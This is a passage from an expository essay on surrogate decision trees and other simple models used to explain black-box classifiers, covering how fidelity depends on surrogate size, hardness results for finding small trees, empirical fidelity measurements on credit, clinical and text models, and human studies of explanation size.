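where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to choose ten features from 20. Allowing a depth of two adds nothing. A second answer either agrees with the first or cancels it, so it never improves the guess. At a depth of three, the best tree follows the majority of three features. For the quarter of applicants whose three answers agree, the tree is right 76.0% of the time, and for the others 59.3%, so its fidelity is 63.4%. To get past 90% the tree has to be 19 tests deep, and the smallest exact tree has 705,432 leaves.

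A sum of 21 equal weights with a threshold of 11 copies the same f exactly. So does a TREPAN tree with one test, "at least 11 of these 21", although few readers could easily keep 21 conditions in mind.

Trees represent some classifiers better than sums do. Suppose a lender has 16 loan products, and a different yes-or-no feature decides the application for each product. Four more yes-or-no features identify the product. A tree with 32 leaves and a depth of five can reproduce every decision by testing those four features and then the deciding one. Adding up the 16 deciding features with equal weights gives less than 60% fidelity.

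| Classifier | Exact decision tree | Sum with equal weights | An exact decision diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity of 20 features | 1,048,576 leaves | 58.8% fidelity | 39 tests |
| Majority of 21 features | 705,432 leaves | exact | 121 tests |
| 16 products, one deciding feature each | 32 leaves | 59.8% fidelity | 31 tests |

The last column illustrates the remark in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that decision diagrams can be compact where trees are exponentially large, because a diagram's branches can rejoin. A diagram for parity only has to track whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd or even, so it needs at most two tests per feature. Lyu and colleagues get a similar saving by chaining small trees, each of which passes its output to the next as an extra feature. By their bounds, a chain for 20-bit parity needs at most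 400 parameters, while a single tree needs at least 524,288 even if it is allowed to misclassify a quarter of the inputs.

The required size depends just as heavily on D. Suppose that 15 of the 20 features in the parity example are rare warning flags, each independently set for 0.5% of applicants, while the other five stay uniform. A tree that tests only those five has 32 leaves. It disagrees with the classifier only when an odd number of flags are set, so its fidelity is (1 + 0.99^15)/2, or 93%. For the same classifier, 90% fidelity now takes at most 32 leaves, compared with 839,000 under uniform inputs.

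With numeric features, the number of features can also affect how large a tree is needed. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) considers functions of d features with finite total variation V (roughly, functions that do not go up and down without limit). It bounds the error of a suitable tree with T nodes by a constant times V × T^(−1/d). Halving this bound takes four times as many nodes for two features and about a thousand times as many for ten. This is only an upper bound, and a function that uses only two of its ten features needs no larger a tree than a function of two features.

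### When one depth is enough for every D

Since D matters so much, it is natural to ask which classifiers have a shallow surrogate under every D. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, answer this for trees whose tests come from a fixed class H, such as thresholds on single features. Write depth(ε, D) for the depth of the shallowest such tree that disagrees with f on at most a share ε of D. They define three properties:

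- f is approximable by H if depth(ε, D) is finite for every D and every ε > 0.
- f is interpretable by H if there is one function r such that, for every D, depth(ε, D) ≤ r(ε) once ε is small enough. How small may depend on D.
- f is uniformly interpretable by H if some r satisfies depth(ε, D) ≤ r(ε) for every D and every ε.

One would expect a whole range of behaviour here, with depth growing slowly for some classifiers as ε shrinks and very fast for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that there is no such range, provided that H has a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many ways the tests can divide a set of points, which is finite for thresholds on a fixed number of features). Exactly one of these holds for every f:

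1. f is not approximable by H.
2. f is approximable but not interpretable by H.
3. f is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. There is a number κ, which depends only on f and H, such that a tree of depth at most κ meets any tolerance under any D.

A disk in the plane illustrates the cases. Let f accept a point if it lies within distance 1 of the origin, and suppose first that tests may use only the horizontal coordinate. If half of D is at the centre of the disk and half is at a point directly above it, outside the disk, then every tree gives the two points the same class. Every tree is therefore wrong on half of D, so f is not approximable.

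The disk is an example of the second case if any straight line may serve as a test. Enough lines will approximate it as closely as one likes under any given D, but no fixed number of lines is enough for every D. Suppose D lies entirely in a thin ring around the edge of the disk. A regular polygon whose outline stays within the ring needs 16 sides if the ring extends 0.01 to either side of the edge, and 158 if it extends 0.0001.

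The third case occurs if no input falls in a margin just outside the disk, say between distances 1 and 1.1. A regular octagon drawn around the disk then separates the two classes exactly, so eight tests are enough for every D that has no inputs in the margin.

The second case can arise even with simple shapes. Suppose f approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts, and each test in the tree compares one of the two amounts with a threshold. Let D consist of 2,000 equally likely applicants, with two applicants at each income of i thousand, for i from 1 to 1,000. One has debts of i − ½ thousand and the other has debts of i + ½ thousand. Each leaf covers a rectangle of incomes and debts, and in any rectangle the numbers of approvals and refusals differ by at most one. A tree with 16 leaves therefore matches f on at most (2,000 + 16)/2 applicants, or 50.4%. If incomes and debts were instead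 independent and uniform over the same range, a single test could match f on 75% of applicants. If the tree could compare income with debts directly, it would need only two leaves to match f exactly under any D.

The proof of the theorem depends on whether, for a small fixed margin γ, some depth d is enough for a fidelity of 1/2 + γ under every D. This condition is much weaker than high fidelity. If no depth is enough, Bressan and colleagues take a sequence of distributions on which deeper and deeper trees fall short of that fidelity, and mix them into one D with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They can choose the sequence so that the mixture is a counterexample to any proposed r.

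If some depth d is enough, the proof starts with a finite set of inputs. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a depth-d tree can be chosen at random so that it is right on each input in the set with probability at least 1/2 + γ. A majority vote among enough such trees is right on every input in the set. Replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on, turns the vote into a single deeper tree. The number of trees needed depends on γ, d and the VC dimension but not on ε or D, so the final depth is constant. A sampling argument then extends the result to D. Without a finite VC dimension, the proof shows only that the depth is at most d/(2γ²) × log(1/(2ε)). For d = 3, γ = 0.1 and ε = 5%, that still allows several hundred tests.

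A depth limit k chosen before seeing f is safe only if the person choosing it already knows something about f, the language or D. In the second case, for every k there is a D under which no tree within the limit does noticeably better than guessing. In the third case, κ tests are always enough, but κ depends on f and may exceed k.

The theorem is less informative when there are finitely many inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features, every classifier falls in the third case, because a tree that tests every feature has a depth of 20. Parity therefore counts as uniformly interpretable, even though its tree needs about a million leaves. Bressan and colleagues extend the result to other measures of size, including circuit size, but a constant bound can be huge on those measures too.

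Even when the depth is constant, an explainer who tightens the tolerance may have to publish a different tree. In one of their examples, f picks out 0 from the natural numbers, and each test asks whether the input lies between 1 and some n. D gives 0 a weight of 1/2, 1 a weight of 1/4, 2 a weight of 1/8, and so on. One test is always enough, but n must be at least 6 to bring the disagreement below 1% and at least 9 to bring it below 0.1%.

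### A small tree can exist without anyone finding it

Bressan and colleagues prove that these trees exist but do not address how hard they are to find. The usual greedy method, which picks the test with the largest gain and never reconsiders it, can fail on very small problems.

Suppose f approves an applicant if exactly one of two features, A and B, is true. The features are independent, and each is true for half of the applicants. A decision tree with four leaves matches f exactly. But f approves half of the applicants with A and half of those without it, so testing A first produces two leaves as mixed as the root. The same is true of B and of any irrelevant feature, so every first test has zero gain. A greedy learner that stops at zero gain therefore returns a single leaf with 50% fidelity.

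Continuing to split anyway may not help much. If there are 18 irrelevant features and the learner breaks ties at random, it splits on A or B first only one time in ten. Otherwise the first split is useless, and the same tie recurs in both halves. If the learner continues until every leaf is pure, the tree has about 22,000 leaves on average.

The bank example, where approvals depend on employment, debt and credit history, contains such a pair. A greedy learner splits on employment, finds no further gain and stops at 75% fidelity, whether its budget is five leaves or 500. Exact ties are rare in real data, but a greedy learner can similarly miss a real pattern with a small gain when a split that fits sampling noise appears to gain more.

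Looking two tests ahead solves the problem for A and B, since there are only 190 pairs of features to try. It would fail on parity of three features, and each further step of lookahead takes more computation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a compromise called SPLIT, which optimises the upper levels of the tree exactly and splits greedily near the leaves. It also reports that several studies gained a few percentage points of accuracy by replacing greedy trees with optimal ones. The trees in those studies predicted true labels, but according to the survey, the same solvers work for surrogates if f's outputs replace the labels.

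Query access helps too. An explainer can take an applicant, change one feature at a time, and see which changes alter f's output. The output changes exactly when the explainer changes A or B, so 21 queries identify both features. The noise-sensitivity score of Blanc and colleagues detects such pairs for a similar reason.

But queries don't make the smallest tree easy to find in general. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove that finding a tree with s leaves that matches f within a small constant tolerance is NP-hard, even for an explainer who can query f and draw inputs from D, and who knows that some tree of that size equals f. The fastest known algorithm takes time exponential in the number of features, which may be manageable for 20 features but is infeasible for 100.

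Their proof turns the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover into a problem about trees. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every edge. Koch and colleagues build a classifier whose features record which points are marked, and which outputs "yes" only if the marked points are exactly the two ends of an edge. A tree for this classifier can test the points of a cover first. If none of them is marked, no edge can have both ends marked, so the tree can return "no" without further tests. With n points and m edges, a cover of k points gives a tree with at most k + m + mn leaves. If every cover has at least k′ points, every exact tree has at least k′ + m leaves. The mn term is large enough to hide the difference between a small cover and a large one, so they pad the classifier to make this term hardly matter. They then choose a D that concentrates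 on the inputs that force exact trees to be large, so that approximate copies must be large too.

Since the classifier's definition uses only the edges, its answers are easy to compute. The problem stays hard even if the explainer has full descriptions of f and D, and even if f is itself a decision tree, just not the smallest one.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, show that finding a small tree remains NP-hard even if the tree may be twice as large as necessary, or larger by any other constant factor. The problem is therefore hard even for a reader who would accept 20 leaves where 16 were possible. The proof combines r copies of the classifier by parity, which raises the ratio between the large and small tree sizes to the power r. For example, eight copies turn a ratio of 1.1 into about 2.1. The error tolerance for which they prove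 hardness depends on the size factor, though, so the theorem doesn't settle whether the problem is hard at a tolerance of 5% or 10%.

Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm is much faster than exponential, but it may return a tree with n^O(log s) leaves, where n is the number of features and s is the target number of leaves. For 20 features and a target of 16 leaves, that allows 160,000 leaves, ignoring the constant in the exponent, which is far too many for a person to read.

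Explainers who cannot query f and have only a file of its past decisions are in a worse position. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) show in *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree at least slightly better than guessing, even when a small tree fits f perfectly. So if a fast learner returns a tree with 55% fidelity, f may still have a small, faithful surrogate. The result does not apply to explainers who can query f.

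These theorems all rely on a D that somebody constructed to be difficult, and uniform inputs are much easier. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) restates a result from 2022 for explainers who can query f. When the features are yes-or-no and D is uniform, an algorithm can get within ε of the best fidelity that any tree with s leaves achieves, in time

poly(n) × (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)).

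This is the fixed-size problem, and the algorithm works even if f is not a small tree. Its running time is almost polynomial in s, but the algorithm is not practical. For 16 leaves and ε = 5%, the second factor in the running time exceeds ten billion even with the hidden constant set to one.

Whether a truly polynomial algorithm exists for uniform inputs seems to be open. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) describes a 2023 result as ruling one out. But Koch and colleagues acknowledge in their coding-theory paper that all existing lower bounds, including their own, need a worst-case distribution. I trust their account, since they have proved several of those bounds.

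Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about a particular lender's classifier. Exact solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, according to the combinatorial-optimisation survey, and they routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems. An explainer who wants a faithful tree with 16 leaves on a moderate number of features should try an exact solver before concluding that no such tree exists.

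### Finding out why fidelity is low

A surrogate may have low fidelity because the size budget is too small, the explanation language is wrong, or the search was poor, and the cause cannot be identified from the score alone. The last column of the table below shows that each of these can produce the same 75% fidelity for the bank's classifier.

The explainer can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring fidelity on fresh inputs from the same D. Checking the search first makes sense, because a poor search can make any budget or language look inadequate. An exact solver can prove that no tree of the given size does better on the sample, which rules out the search as the cause for that sample. If the problem is too large for a solver, the explainer can label the inputs with a known tree of the permitted size and see whether the learner recovers it. Recovery is weaker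 evidence than a proof, because the known tree may be easier to find than the best surrogate of f.

The size budget should go up in large steps. If a classifier outputs the majority value of 21 features, increasing the surrogate tree's depth from one to two does not improve fidelity, and someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that size was not the problem. A richer language for the tests can also often replace a larger tree. If either change improves fidelity, the explainer has to decide whether the reader would prefer more leaves or more complicated tests.

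| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Bank example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Keep the budget and language; use an exact solver or look further ahead | A better surrogate of the same size | Five leaves: greedy 75%, exact 100% |
| Budget | Keep the language and a good search; double the limit several times | Fidelity rises to the required level as size grows | Exact search: three leaves 75%, five leaves 100% |
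| Language | Keep the budget and a good search; add new kinds of test, or try another model form | Fidelity jumps without an increase in size | Three leaves: ordinary tests 75%, with an equality test 100% |

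## How fidelity changes with size on trained classifiers

No small tree approximates a parity function or a random table well, but people don't use these functions for decisions such as granting loans. Researchers have measured fidelity on trained classifiers, both by enlarging the surrogate while keeping f fixed and by changing f while keeping the surrogate's size fixed. In these experiments, mostly on data with fewer than a hundred columns, small trees match f much better than in the worst cases. On several of the datasets, a tree with at most eight leaves agrees with f on about nine inputs in ten, although a constant answer sometimes agrees almost as often.

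### Larger trees for the same black box

In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) describe a program that answers questions about a decision tree, such as what a refused applicant would have to change. When the classifier is a black box, the program works on a surrogate tree, so its answers depend on the tree's fidelity. In their main test, f is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, and it uses eight features to predict whether a person in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000. They held out 30% of the people from XGBoost's training, fitted the surrogates to its outputs on 70% of those, and measured fidelity on the remaining 4,400 or so.

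| Maximum depth | Most leaves possible | Fidelity | People out of 100 who get a rule, at 80% / 95% leaf agreement | People whose class in the tree can change with age and sex alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% | 81 / 70 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% | 82 / 71 | 10.3% |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% | 92 / 76 | 10.1% |

Increasing the tree's depth from three to four removed about a quarter of its disagreement with f, and going from four to five removed about an eighth of what was left. The second step brought the tree into agreement with f on a net 35 or so of the 4,400 people. When State and colleagues tried deeper trees, the number of leaves kept growing exponentially with depth while fidelity levelled off. The depth-three tree is sufficient at a tolerance of 10%, but at 5% even the depth-five tree disagrees with f slightly too often.

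State and colleagues do not report how often XGBoost predicts the higher income, so their figures give only a range for the fidelity of a single leaf that puts everyone in the lower class. In the data, 23.9% of people earn more than $50,000, and XGBoost misclassifies 14.9% of people. If all its errors were missed high earners, it would predict a high income for 9.0% of people, and if they were all false alarms, for 38.8%. The single leaf's fidelity is therefore between about 61% and 91%, and the tree of depth three beats it by between 1 and 31 percentage points.

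The fourth column shows how many people received a dependable rule, which overall fidelity does not measure. REASONX lets a user request that a rule be returned only if f gives the same class to at least a chosen share of the inputs in the leaf. At 95%, the tree of depth three gave a rule to 70 of 100 people and the tree of depth four to 71, although the deeper tree's fidelity was almost two points higher. The sample is small, but it suggests that fidelity can rise while the number of people with a dependable reason barely changes.

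The last column shows how a size budget can affect an audit. State and colleagues counted how many of 1,000 people could get a different class from the surrogate if only their age and sex changed. An auditor who stopped at depth three would report a count nearly a third higher than an auditor who went on to depth five. Both counts describe the surrogate, so a direct test on XGBoost would be more reliable.

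In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) fitted trees to three classifiers of credit data from FICO. Trees with a maximum depth of six had 51 to 57 leaves and a fidelity of 94% to 95%. Larger trees, with 136 to 177 leaves, reached 100%. Di Castro and Bertini do not mention held-out inputs, so the larger trees' results are weak evidence of fidelity on new applicants.

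One of the three classifiers was a linear discriminant, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. A single weighted sum copies it exactly for every possible applicant, while the tree needed 136 leaves to match it on the sample alone. The extra size that theory predicts for trees that imitate sums therefore also appears with trained classifiers, though on a much smaller scale.

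### One size, different data and models

State and colleagues also fitted depth-three surrogates to XGBoost models for four credit datasets. Fidelity ranged from 76.7% on the South German credit data to 98.3% on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The same size budget can therefore give very different fidelities, but these two extremes need cautious interpretation.

The German dataset has only 1,000 applicants. The splits left 210 for fitting the surrogate and 90 for testing it, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. The tree may also be poor because it was fitted to too few of f's predictions. XGBoost could have labelled thousands of generated applicants with very little computation, so this low score does not show that eight leaves are too few.

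In Give Me Some Credit, 93% of the borrowers did not default. A classifier trained on such data usually predicts default less often than it happens, so a single leaf that always predicts no default would probably agree with the classifier on more than 93% of borrowers. The 98.3% fidelity here may therefore be less impressive than the 90.5% on Australian credit data, where the true classes are split 56 to 44.

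Changing the dataset changes the features, sample size and class balance at once. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, make a cleaner comparison by varying the kind of black box on the same patients. They trained four kinds of model to predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 clinical features. All four ranked patients by risk almost equally well, with C statistics (the same measure as AUROC) between 0.789 and 0.794. They then made three copies of each model with a planted flaw, such as a subgroup whose risk the model understates, and fitted surrogates to all 32 models.

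The analyst's surrogate had the same form throughout: a sum of 42 terms, with curves for the three continuous features and two interactions. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote larger surrogates, with a median of 128 terms. R² compares the surrogate's log-odds with those of the black box on later patients:

| Black box | R², 42 terms | R², median of 128 terms | Reduction in unexplained variance |
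| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.988 | 0.995 | 58% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.973 | 0.990 | 63% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.948 | 0.977 | 56% |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.941 | 21% |

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model with a few pairwise interactions. The order of the rows depends partly on the explanation language. The analyst's surrogate has the same kinds of curve and the same two interactions as the logistic regression, so it could copy the unflawed version of that model almost perfectly. The neural network has a different form and was the hardest model to copy with either surrogate.

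When the number of terms tripled, the unexplained variance fell by more than half for three kinds of model, but by only a fifth for the neural network. The smaller and larger surrogates also had different authors, so the drop may not be due to size alone. Still, something other than the number of terms seems to limit the fidelity of the network's surrogates. Lack of access to the network's weights is unlikely to be the cause, because R² rose only from 0.947 to 0.951 when Liu and Yang let the language model read the weights of the two unflawed networks.

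Accuracy, then, is a poor guide to the size a surrogate needs, as Müller and colleagues' credit networks also suggested.

### Deeper networks and local surrogates

If a more complex black box needs a larger surrogate, fidelity at a fixed size should fall as a network gets deeper. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested this by adding hidden layers to neural networks. It used only local surrogates and measured fidelity as the R² on random variations of the input being explained.

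The surrogates compared were a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree. A neural decision tree replaces each yes-or-no test with tanh(γ × (feature − threshold)), which changes smoothly from −1 to 1. The method starts from an ordinary tree and adjusts all the thresholds and leaves together to match the network. This makes the surrogate more flexible, but each input partly follows several paths, so one path no longer gives the complete reason for the output.

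Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report that the linear surrogate's R² often fell below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers. The ordinary tree stopped improving or got worse at two or three layers, and the neural decision tree was affected least. These results fit poorly with their main experiment, in which the network had four hidden layers and the linear surrogate's R² ranged from 0.243 to 0.886 across the eight datasets. Fidelity plausibly falls as layers are added, but how much it falls evidently depends on more than the number of layers.

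The main experiment is more informative about the form of the surrogate, because it shows that a form that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another. On California house prices, the tree reached 0.890 and the linear model 0.297. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the tree reached only 0.506, the neural decision tree 0.713 and the linear model 0.865.

A global linear surrogate is also a linear model within each neighbourhood, so its average squared error over all the neighbourhoods can't be lower than that of the best local linear models. The same holds for trees with a given number of leaves. If simple surrogates fail locally, a global surrogate of the same form and size must therefore make errors at least as large on those inputs.

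A global linear model can still have a high R² where local linear models have low ones. Suppose f's outputs have a variance of 1 within each neighbourhood, and the best local linear model explains only 0.2 of it, for a local R² of 0.2. If the neighbourhood averages have a variance of 9, the total variance is 10, and a global linear model with a mean squared error of 1 has an R² of 0.9. Agreement on classes can be higher still. If f's probability of approval varies between 0.90 and 0.99 in some neighbourhood, a surrogate that always predicts "approve" agrees with f on every input there, whatever its R². The experiment gives a reason to expect larger errors from small global surrogates of deep networks, but no estimate of their fidelity.

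State and colleagues compared local and global trees on the same data, again with a maximum depth of three. For each of 100 people, they generated 10,000 similar inputs by varying only the continuous features, by up to one standard deviation. Local fidelity was higher than global fidelity on four of the five datasets. On the German credit data it was 95.2%, compared with 76.7% for the global tree, but only three of the 20 German features are continuous, so the local tree had much less variation to reproduce. For 35 of the 100 people, the program found no rule for the opposite class. State and colleagues attribute this to neighbourhoods in which f's class never changes. In such a neighbourhood, a single leaf is a perfect surrogate. In Give Me Some Credit, all ten features are continuous, and local fidelity was 87.4%, below the global 98.3%.

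### Text and images

The columns in a loan file are already features that people can read. A text classifier receives a sequence of words and an image classifier receives pixels, so for these the explainer has to choose the features before choosing the surrogate's size.

Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, trained recurrent neural networks, which read a text word by word, on three tasks. The networks sorted questions into 50 topics, phrases from film reviews into five levels of approval, and text messages into spam and other messages. One kind of surrogate listed, for each class, the words that LIME most often found important, and assigned a text to a class according to these lists. Fidelity rose steeply with the length of the lists and then levelled off:

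| Words per class | Questions | Film reviews | Text messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60.4% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 20 | 69.4% | 70.8% | 68.1% |
| 30 | 83.9% | 81.6% | 81.5% |
| 40 | 85.0% | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| 50 | 85.7% | 84.1% | 84.4% |

With ten features per class, the same method reached 81% to 84% on three tabular datasets. A budget of ten would have looked reasonable for tabular data but would have been much too small for text. Thirty words per class is not a small budget when there are 50 classes, since the lists may contain up to 1,500 words in total.

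Moradi and Samwald's method looks for words, or sets of words, that occur mainly in texts of one class. On the questions, it needed 40 word sets in total to reach 76% fidelity, whereas LIME needed 70 and MUSE, which looks for frequent words, needed 80. All three methods explained the same network, so the way a method selects its terms can double the size that a surrogate appears to need. With 40 word sets for 50 topics, at least ten topics presumably have none, so the surrogate can never predict them.

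Some of the missing fidelity may be out of reach at any size. Let φ(x) be the readable features of an input x. Two inputs with the same φ(x) get the same answer from every surrogate, so the highest possible fidelity is

E[max_c Pr(f(x) = c | φ(x))],

where c runs over the classes and E is the average over D. Suppose φ records only which words occur. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" then look identical. If pairs like this make up 10% of the phrases, and f gives the two members of each pair different classes equally often, no surrogate can exceed 95%, however many words it uses. Adding word order to the features would remove the limit, at the cost of longer rules.

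For images, the closest test uses Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's set of 1,797 handwritten digits, with 64 pixels as features. Even around a single digit, the linear surrogate had an R² of 0.243 and the tree 0.440. Rules about the darkness of individual pixels would tell a reader little anyway. State and colleagues suggest using concepts as features for images, such as whether a digit contains a closed loop. The tree might then be small and readable, but another model would have to detect the loop, and the explanation would depend on that model too.

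### The measurements side by side

The figures below can't be ranked against each other because class agreement, R² on log-odds and R² on a local neighbourhood measure different things. Seppäläinen and colleagues define fidelity as a loss, so lower is better in their results. Always predicting the mean gives an R² of 0 by definition. None of the studies that measure class agreement reports the share of f's most common class, so the last column gives the share of the most common true class instead, where known.

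| Study and black box | Features | Inputs used for D | Surrogate and size | Fidelity | Constant answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State and colleagues: XGBoost, census income | 8 | held-out people | tree, depth 3 / 4 / 5 | 92.1% / 94.0% / 94.8% | missing; 76% of true labels |
| Same: XGBoost, South German credit | 20 | held-out people | tree, depth 3 | 76.7% | missing; 70% of true labels |
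| Same: XGBoost, Give Me Some Credit | 10 | held-out people | tree, depth 3 | 98.3% | missing; 93% of true labels |
| Same: XGBoost, credit-card default | 11 | held-out people | tree, depth 3 | 92.1% | missing; 78% of true labels |
| Same: XGBoost, Australian credit | 14 | held-out people | tree, depth 3 | 90.5% | missing; 56% of true labels |
| Liu and Yang: boosted trees, stroke | 25 | later patients | sum, 42 / about 128 terms | R² 0.948 / 0.977 | 0 |
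| Same: neural network, stroke | 25 | later patients | sum, 42 / about 128 terms | R² 0.925 / 0.941 | 0 |
| Di Castro and Bertini: nearest neighbours, FICO credit | number not given | no held-out inputs mentioned | tree, 56 / 118 / 177 leaves | 94.0% / 97.6% / 100% | missing |
| Same: neural network, FICO credit | number not given | no held-out inputs mentioned | tree, 51 / 102 / 163 leaves | 94.2% / 97.7% / 100% | missing |
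| Moradi and Samwald: recurrent network, question topics | words | test questions | LIME lists, 10 / 30 / 50 words per class | 60.4% / 83.9% / 85.7% | missing |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos: neural network, digits | 64 pixels | variations of one input | local linear model / tree, sizes not given | R² 0.243 / 0.440 | 0 |

The missing baselines matter most for the high percentages. For the text results, it is unclear which baseline would apply, because Moradi and Samwald define fidelity for a single class and do not explain how they combined the classes. Always answering with the most common topic would score 2% if all 50 topics count equally, or that topic's share of the questions if all questions count equally.

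### Why a curve levels off

A curve of fidelity against size shows where a particular learner stops gaining fidelity on a particular D, and how much extra size the last few points of fidelity require. Practical tree learners are usually heuristic, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) points out, so each value on the curve is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the best fidelity possible at that size.

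A plateau in fidelity can come from the explanation language or the search. Over a short range of sizes it can also come from the budget, since fidelity may rise again at larger sizes. On the census data, another possible cause is a shortage of training examples. Vidal and Schiffer's exact copies of tree ensembles show that a tree that tests single features can in principle match XGBoost, though it may have to be enormous. But the surrogates were trained on only about 10,000 of XGBoost's predictions, so a tree with thousands of leaves would have had only a few examples in each.

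To check for this, the explainer can measure fidelity on both the fitting inputs and new ones. If the tree agrees with f on 99% of the fitting inputs but only 95% of the new ones, it has probably overfitted the sample, and querying f on more inputs should help. If agreement is 95% on both, more queries of the same kind will probably do little, and the explainer should try a better search or a richer language.

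### From small tables to larger models

The largest networks in these experiments are small by current standards. For the 30-feature breast-cancer data, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's four-layer network has about 190,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The percentages in the table cannot be used to predict how well a tree with 16 leaves would copy a large language model.

However many parameters f has, the surrogate only has to reproduce its answers on D. Ozaki and colleagues' small trees could match BERT's choice of pronoun because the sentences varied in only three respects. A large language model given the same eight columns as the census classifier might be no harder to copy than XGBoost, or its answers might be erratic and need a huge tree. A lender could find out with a sweep like that of State and colleagues, which takes about 15,000 queries.

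If the same model takes applicants' letters as input, the sweep has to vary the features as well as the size. The lender might first fit surrogates that use 10, 30 and 100 words, then repeat this with features such as "mentions a missed payment" or "names an employer". A jump in fidelity at the same size would mean that the word features had been limiting fidelity.

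## Does a smaller surrogate help people understand the model?

A lender can fit surrogates of several sizes to measure how much fidelity each extra leaf adds, but this won't show how many leaves a loan officer can follow. Setting any size budget assumes that people understand smaller models better. This must be true at the extremes, since nobody could follow a tree with a million leaves, but the assumption needs evidence when the choice is between something like 8, 16 and 32 leaves, as it usually is.

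The evidence that smaller models help people varies by task. Researchers have asked people to predict a model's output, work out what would change it, notice the model's mistakes, and rate how clear the model seems. People predict a smaller model's output more quickly and sometimes more accurately. The evidence of a benefit is weaker for the other tasks, and there is hardly any for noticing mistakes.

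The main experiments on explanation size are several years old. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, a 2025 review, takes its evidence on size from a 2018 study with 100 participants, in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

### Predicting the output

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested the effect of size directly. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or drugs would suit an imaginary alien, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the conclusion of each line had 2 or 5 terms. Participants predicted a suitable food or drug, checked a recommendation, or decided whether changing one condition would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 300 people for this part of the study and kept 128,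 after excluding those who failed the practice questions or took more than five minutes over one question.

Each extra line added about 1.0 seconds to a correct answer in the food version and 1.2 in the drug version, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The results table shows a significant effect only for the drug version, but the text reports it for the food version. Accuracy did not fall significantly with more lines. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably led to slower answers. In their pilot studies, time limits made people much less accurate.

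*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), a far larger project, found a clear effect on accuracy. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear regression. The regression used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

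In the first two experiments, about 1,600 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. People who saw two coefficients guessed best, while those who saw eight did worst, even compared with people who saw none. The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For an apartment with two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet, it predicts $1.58 million, which many people could work out in their heads. The eight-feature model has six more products to add. People without coefficients had seen only ten examples of the model's predictions, and guessing from those apparently worked better than attempting the longer sum.

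This is the best evidence for keeping a model small, but it compares only two sizes, and the task was to give a price rather than a class. To predict a class, a reader only needs to know which side of a threshold the total falls on, so a rough sum may be enough.

### Working out what would change it

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, and questions of this kind are harder than predicting the output. In the size experiment of Lage and colleagues, people took 14 seconds longer to answer them than to make a prediction in the food version, and 21 seconds longer in the drug version. Both differences are larger than the time added by going from two lines to ten. The odds of a correct answer were about a quarter to a fifth of those for prediction, so someone who predicted correctly 95% of the time would get roughly 80% of these questions right. Lage and colleagues suggest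 that people first work out the original output and then reason about the change.

Bastani and colleagues asked such questions of 46 graduate students with machine learning backgrounds. The students read two surrogates of the diabetes forest, the 31-node tree and a much shorter list of if-then-else rules. One question asked which patients a hospital should help quit smoking to reduce their risk of diabetes. Overall, the students answered more accurately with the tree, the larger surrogate (p = 0.02). They did at least as well with a 15-node tree for the pole-balancing controller as with a smaller set of rules, but that difference was not significant.

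Lakkaraju and colleagues showed each of 33 people one of three rule-based surrogates of their depression network. They asked, for example, whether participants could be sure that a 65-year-old woman was healthy, and if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using versions of the MUSE surrogate built around the features in each question.

| Surrogate | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
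| --- | --- | --- |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 |
| Unordered rule set | 89.2% | 231 |
| Ordered rule list | 83.7% | 369 |
| MUSE, built around the question | 98.3% | 78 |

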